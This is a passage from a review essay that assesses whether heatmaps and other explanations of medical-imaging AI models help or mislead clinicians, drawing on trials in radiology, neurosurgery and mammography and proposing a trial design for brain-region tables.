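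For diabetic macular oedema, 82% of the heatmap's attribution fell inside the retina, over 25 percentage points more than for any of the ordinary networks. But this figure depends on which part of the network Grad-CAM explains. When Chang and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to ten different points in the same trained network, the share inside the retina ranged from 12% to 82%. The point that gave 82% had the worst score of the ten on an insertion test, and the point with the best insertion score had only 17% inside the retina. The full model did well on a deletion test, so the evidence on faithfulness is mixed, but the heatmap with the most attribution inside the retina was not the most faithful by every measure.

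### What carries over to named brain regions

These hit rates don't apply directly to a table of brain regions. Pooling a heatmap's values by region makes the task easier when the regions are large, because a heatmap that misses a nodule by a centimetre may still give the highest score to the correct lobe of the lung. A miss of the same size to the side of the hippocampus would fall in a different structure.

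An enlarged heart is the closest equivalent in the chest to a shrunken hippocampus, because both are abnormalities of size. Wienholt and colleagues point out that radiologists mark the whole heart, while heatmaps typically highlight the edges that distinguish a large heart from a normal one, and that both are reasonable. A faithful heatmap for a shrunken hippocampus might likewise be brightest in the fluid beside it, and the table would then show that attribution under the ventricle.

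In brain imaging, the direct equivalent of the average outline and the moved box is a table that ranks the hippocampus first for every patient. A method that produces a separate table for each patient should have to outperform that fixed table.

Researchers could also test the step from heatmap to atlas on brain scans with outlined tumours or strokes. They would count how often the top-scored region contains the lesion, and compare that with always naming the region where such lesions are most common. Artificial lesions would be better, because researchers could remove each one to check whether the model had relied on it. If the method often named the wrong region for a lesion the model clearly used, researchers would have little reason to trust its score for the hippocampus. A good result would be less conclusive, because lesions are easier to locate than atrophy.

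## Do these explanations help clinicians, or mislead them?

Clinicians often like heatmaps, but in most of the better trials, showing a heatmap with the prediction made clinicians little more accurate than showing the prediction alone. There is also little evidence that heatmaps help clinicians reject wrong predictions, which is one of the main reasons for showing heatmaps.

Researchers who test explanations on clinicians measure several different things. They may ask whether clinicians like the explanation, whether they trust the model, whether they decide correctly, or whether they notice when the model is wrong. Even a rise in correct decisions can hide a problem. Suppose a neurologist sees 100 patients, and the model is right about 90 of them:

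| Her correct decisions | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| When the model is right (90 patients) | 80 | 85 |
| When the model is wrong (10 patients) | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 86 | 88 |

The heatmaps raise the clinician's accuracy from 86% to 88%, but she catches only three of the model's ten errors instead of six. At a hospital where the model was right about only 60% of patients, the same heatmaps would lower her accuracy from 77% to 69%.

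### Do clinicians like and trust explanations?

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which people judged explanations of imaging models. Attribution methods such as heatmaps featured in 37 of them. Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten participants, and the reviewers rated about 60% of them as having a high risk of bias. These are the results from the studies that measured each outcome directly:

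| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the explanation | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust in the model | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Not accepting wrong predictions | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Explanations do well when researchers ask clinicians for their opinion and much less well in the last row, which has only six studies. The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions are also weaker evidence for explanations than they seem, because clinicians in some of these studies got a prediction along with the explanation, and the prediction may account for most of the improvement.

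Clinicians can't reliably judge whether they understand an explanation. In one of the reviewed studies, 27 ophthalmologists judged six kinds of model output and often rated their understanding higher than it actually was.

Evidence that explanations increase clinicians' trust is mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven imaging studies. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that clinicians trusted a model more when its reasons matched their own, but the correlation was only 0.087, so matching reasons accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trust. This analysis left out cases in which the clinician and the model disagreed on the diagnosis, where a convincing explanation could do the most harm.

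Explanations can also leave clinicians distrusting an accurate model. Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, trained a network that recognised a group of muscle diseases on MRI with 95% accuracy. They showed its heatmaps for five scans to seven radiologists, who complained of colour outside the relevant muscles and called some maps "very broad and generic". None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant or misleading areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

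The radiologists had good reason to distrust the heatmaps, which also did poorly on faithfulness. Blurring the highest-scored areas first changed the model's prediction about as much as blurring the lowest-scored areas first. But a bad heatmap isn't evidence that the prediction is wrong, and a radiologist who ignored this model because of its maps would lose a useful second opinion. The study doesn't show whether radiologists would do that, because they didn't make diagnoses both with and without the maps. The researchers also didn't report how much the radiologists had trusted the model beforehand.

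Lower trust is appropriate when the model is poor. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, using X-rays of the arm and hand. Their model had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of 21 hospital examinations. Calling every patient healthy would have been right just as often. Participants saw a heatmap, then the model's diagnosis and confidence. Their trust fell during the study, but the feedback still influenced them. It improved accuracy in general, but not when the model was wrong or when students looked at X-rays that showed an abnormality.

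### A biased model with revealing heatmaps

The largest of these trials tested whether heatmaps stop a biased model from misleading clinicians. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

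Each clinician diagnosed two patients without help, and baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They diagnosed six other patients after also seeing a model's predictions, which came from a standard model for three patients and a deliberately biased one for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age but presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, so the colour lay over the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae instead of the lungs.

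These are the changes in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the standard model. The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the loss, or 2.3 points, and this recovery was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than their data allow. The confidence interval for the recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps could have undone more than half the damage or made it slightly worse.

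The averages suggest that if a hospital's AI predictions were a mixture of those in the trial, clinicians without heatmaps would do worse than with no AI once about 20% of the predictions were biased. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about 33%. These figures are rough because the estimates behind them are uncertain, but even if the threshold were 33%, heatmaps wouldn't make a badly biased model safe.

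This result is discouraging because the conditions were favourable. The heatmaps showed the shortcut the model used, and it lay outside the lungs. But the clinicians still had to understand that the colour showed what the model had used, recognise that bones are not evidence of pneumonia, and conclude that the prediction was unreliable. A clinician could also have dismissed the coloured bones as noise.

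A bias is also harder to notice from only a few predictions. If an explanation colours the bones on one X-ray, a clinician may dismiss it as a glitch, but seeing this on the X-rays of 50 elderly patients would suggest that the model detects age. Each clinician in the trial saw only three biased cases, so the trial can't show whether they would have learned to recognise the pattern after seeing more.

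### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and a faithful heatmap

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, tested heatmaps on brain MRI. They asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most of them still in training, to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of a common type of brain tumour, from lower grades. The model was right about 22 of the 25 scans. The researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 explanation methods because it was the most faithful to this model, so the trial was a fairer test of heatmaps than most.

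For each scan, the neurosurgeons first answered on their own. They could then change their answer after seeing the model's prediction, and again after seeing the heatmap. Their average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. Only the first improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.35 for the second). Ud Din and colleagues give the overall rise as an example of a positive effect on decisions, although 5.2 of the 6 percentage points came from the prediction.

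They also report that the heatmaps prompted 13 changes in 759 decisions, and that four of the 13 (31%) were wrong. After seeing the prediction alone, the neurosurgeons had made 44 changes, of which eight (18%) were wrong. With so few changes, the difference between 31% and 18% could easily be due to chance.

A better way to judge the heatmaps is to separate the decisions by whether the model was right. These counts come from Jin and colleagues' diagram of how the decisions changed:

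| Neurosurgeons' correct decisions | Alone | With prediction | With heatmap too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| Model wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

When the model was wrong, its prediction led the neurosurgeons to make eight extra errors, and adding the heatmaps corrected a net of only one. The neurosurgeons did no better with the model's help than the model did alone. If the heatmaps had shown them when to disagree with the model, they should have done better together than either did alone.

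Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they gave no explicit reasons and described no clinical features. A heatmap can show that the model used the edge of a tumour, but a neurosurgeon needs to know what about the edge suggested glioblastoma. The neurosurgeons also disagreed about the heatmaps. When they rated how closely each one matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10, the ratings for a single heatmap typically varied by almost 3 points in either direction.

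Trust followed a different pattern from accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 10, the neurosurgeons' trust in the model rose from 5.3 to 6.7 when they saw a simple table of its test results, before they had seen any heatmaps. It was 6.6 after they had used the predictions and heatmaps. The table therefore seems to have raised trust more than the explanations did.

The trial could have missed a small benefit. Jin and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect the effect of the prediction, not the additional effect of a heatmap. The neurosurgeons also gave three answers in a row about each scan, and some may have been reluctant to change their minds again. A separate group who saw the prediction and heatmap together would have avoided this problem.

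### Trials in which explanations helped

The best evidence that explanations can improve accuracy comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw only the model's predictions had a balanced accuracy of 79.1%, compared with 83.8% for those who also saw explanations. The 4.7-point difference was statistically significant (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

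Both groups detected disease at an average rate of 90.4%, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. If this rate is the percentage of diseased patients the radiologists identified, they correctly cleared about 68% of healthy patients without explanations and 77% with them.

One possible reason is that a radiologist can check an explanation for a lung lesion. If the model reports a lesion and its explanation points to a normal blood vessel, the radiologist can look there and dismiss the report. Explanations for Alzheimer's disease are rarely so easy to check, because a neurologist who looks at the hippocampus still has to decide whether it is abnormally small.

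Other positive results come from weaker designs. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But people usually read an image faster the second time, and they may notice something they missed before. The researchers could have separated the effect of the heatmaps from the effect of rereading by showing the heatmaps first in half the readings.

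Some of the other studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed found that explanations had no benefit or did harm. Natali and colleagues (2023) added coloured heatmaps to predictions for 16 orthopaedic readers and saw no improvement in accuracy. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The more detailed versions were harder to understand, did not raise trust and led to less accurate diagnoses than the simplest version. A map can draw some of a clinician's limited attention away from the image.

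### How strongly do clinicians follow wrong advice?

Overreliance, or automation bias, is the tendency to accept a computer's advice when other evidence contradicts it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong this bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

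| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect may be different in practice, because the AI was simulated and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, more than a hospital would probably accept. But radiologists who rarely encounter an error may be even less prepared for one.

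Explanations haven't clearly solved this problem. Ud Din and colleagues describe a mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, whether the radiologists saw them alone or with numerical descriptions of the finding. The researchers had designed the explanations by hand, so a technical fault in an attribution method can't explain the result.

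Clinicians may not use explanations as designers expect. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eye movements and found that they did not look at explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe. A physician who hasn't noticed that the advice is unsafe has no special reason to examine the explanation. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' trial were more likely to want an explanation when they disagreed with the model. That could help them reconsider, but it wouldn't protect them when they and the model made the same mistake.

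### Would examples, concepts or written reasons work better?

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that two alternatives to heatmaps look more promising. Example-based explanations compare the patient's image with other images, such as similar past cases. Concept-based explanations describe the prediction using features doctors recognise, such as anatomical landmarks. Both are plausible, but there is less evidence for them than the review's conclusion suggests.

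The review's strongest evidence for example-based explanations is an experiment by Mertes and colleagues (2022) with 118 people. It used counterfactual images, which show how an image would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Participants preferred these to LIME and LRP heatmaps, and understood and trusted them more. But the participants weren't medical experts. Two contrasting X-rays may be much clearer than a heatmap to a layperson but may show a radiologist nothing new.

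Two smaller studies did involve clinicians. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a heatmap, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Cabitza and colleagues (2025) showed ten readers evidence for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and helped them match their trust to the quality of the advice. These are the only two positive results in the review's safety category. Both methods are encouraging because they make clinicians compare possibilities before accepting an answer, but 26 readers are too few to settle the question.

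The largest study of concept-based explanations is by Bashir and colleagues (2025), who tested explanations of fetal ultrasound scans with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. Clinicians found the explanations useful in roughly three-quarters of cases. Like the favourable ratings that heatmaps often get, this result measures clinicians' opinions and doesn't show that the explanations improved their decisions.

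In two prostate MRI studies, Gulum and colleagues (2022, 2024) tested attribution maps with ten radiologists each. In one, the maps did not improve lesion detection. In the other, the radiologists rated the maps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. Hamm and colleagues (2023), also working on prostate MRI, gave seven radiologists interactive concept-based explanations and reported better understanding, trust and lesion scoring. The difference might come from the type of explanation, but the studies also differed in their models, tasks and readers.

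In at least one study, explanations made clinicians more confident in a model's predictions whether or not the predictions were correct. Gallée and colleagues (2024) showed six clinicians scores for medical attributes along with typical example images. The result is evidence about explanations that use concepts and examples, although Ud Din and colleagues discuss it as evidence against attribution methods.

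Language models can give their reasons in words, which might supply what Jin and colleagues found missing from heatmaps. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and the others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI, in one of three formats:

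| Format | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, and Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their data on wrong diagnoses don't support this well, because radiologists followed those diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed 80% of the patients correctly when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave one diagnosis with little explanation. The benefit remained when the researchers adjusted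 for the model's correctness, but it was no longer significant when they included only patients for whom the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

Explanations that imitate good clinical practice can still mislead clinicians. With the list of five diagnoses, the radiologists followed the model's first choice more often when it was wrong, even though doctors list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. The list may make the first choice look as if someone has already considered and rejected the others.

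An explanation can also help clinicians catch one kind of error but not another. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists about explanations of a model that stages cancer. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions, but it didn't help them judge whether the model had combined the lesions into the right stage. A table of brain regions might have the same weakness. A neurologist could check whether the hippocampus had shrunk, but not whether the model was right to give it twice as much weight as the parietal cortex.

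### What would a table of named regions add?

None of the trials described so far gave clinicians a table of scores for named brain regions. Ud Din and colleagues' review includes a study of Alzheimer's disease and a study of brain age that used Shapley values, but it lists them under understanding and trust, not diagnostic decisions. Any claim about how such a table affects a neurologist's diagnosis is therefore a guess based on other kinds of explanation.

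A table could make a model's reliance on the wrong evidence harder to dismiss than a heatmap would. If a table for the biased pneumonia model had listed "vertebrae" and "collarbones" at the top, clinicians might have been less likely to dismiss the explanation as noise. But this would help only when the region's name seems irrelevant to the diagnosis, and an atlas table can list a shortcut under ordinary brain regions.

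A table also shares the main weakness that Jin and colleagues identified in heatmaps, since "left hippocampus, +0.9" identifies a region without explaining why it affected the prediction. Adding the region's measured volume and the normal range for the patient's age would help. A neurologist who saw +0.9 beside a normal volume would have a specific reason to question the prediction.

A good trial would randomly assign neurologists to see one of four things:

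- the prediction alone
- the prediction with a heatmap
- the prediction with the patient's own region scores
- the prediction with an average table that is the same for every patient

The average table would serve as a placebo. If it improved decisions as much as the patient's own scores did, the benefit would come from reminding neurologists where to look, not from information about the prediction. The neurologists shouldn't know which table they have, and the researchers should report results separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

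Such a trial would need many wrong predictions. Suppose neurologists reject 50% of them without an explanation and 60% with a table. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 385 decisions about wrong predictions in each group, and more if each neurologist made several decisions. Jin and colleagues had 89 such decisions in total. A trial could include more errors than the model normally makes, but if errors became too common, neurologists would learn to distrust every prediction.

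### What regulators expect from explanations

Regulators have treated explanations partly as a safety measure. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees AI software used in health care, calls on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review the reasoning, according to the University of Michigan. Jabbour and colleagues also describe regulatory guidance that calls for explanations as a way to mitigate models' errors. They designed their trial because nobody had established that explanations have this effect.

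Ud Din and colleagues argue that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that any explanation makes a model safer. They are right about heatmaps shown to clinicians during diagnosis. A developer could add a heatmap to meet a demand for transparency, and clinicians might still follow the model's errors as often as before. Regulators could instead ask for a trial that includes wrong predictions and reports how often clinicians reject them with and without the explanation.

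Transparency would still be useful. The heatmaps showed what was wrong with the biased pneumonia model, even though they failed to protect clinicians from its errors. An engineer who examined several hundred of them before the model reached a hospital would have been much more likely to notice the highlighted bones than a clinician with one X-ray and a patient struggling to breathe.
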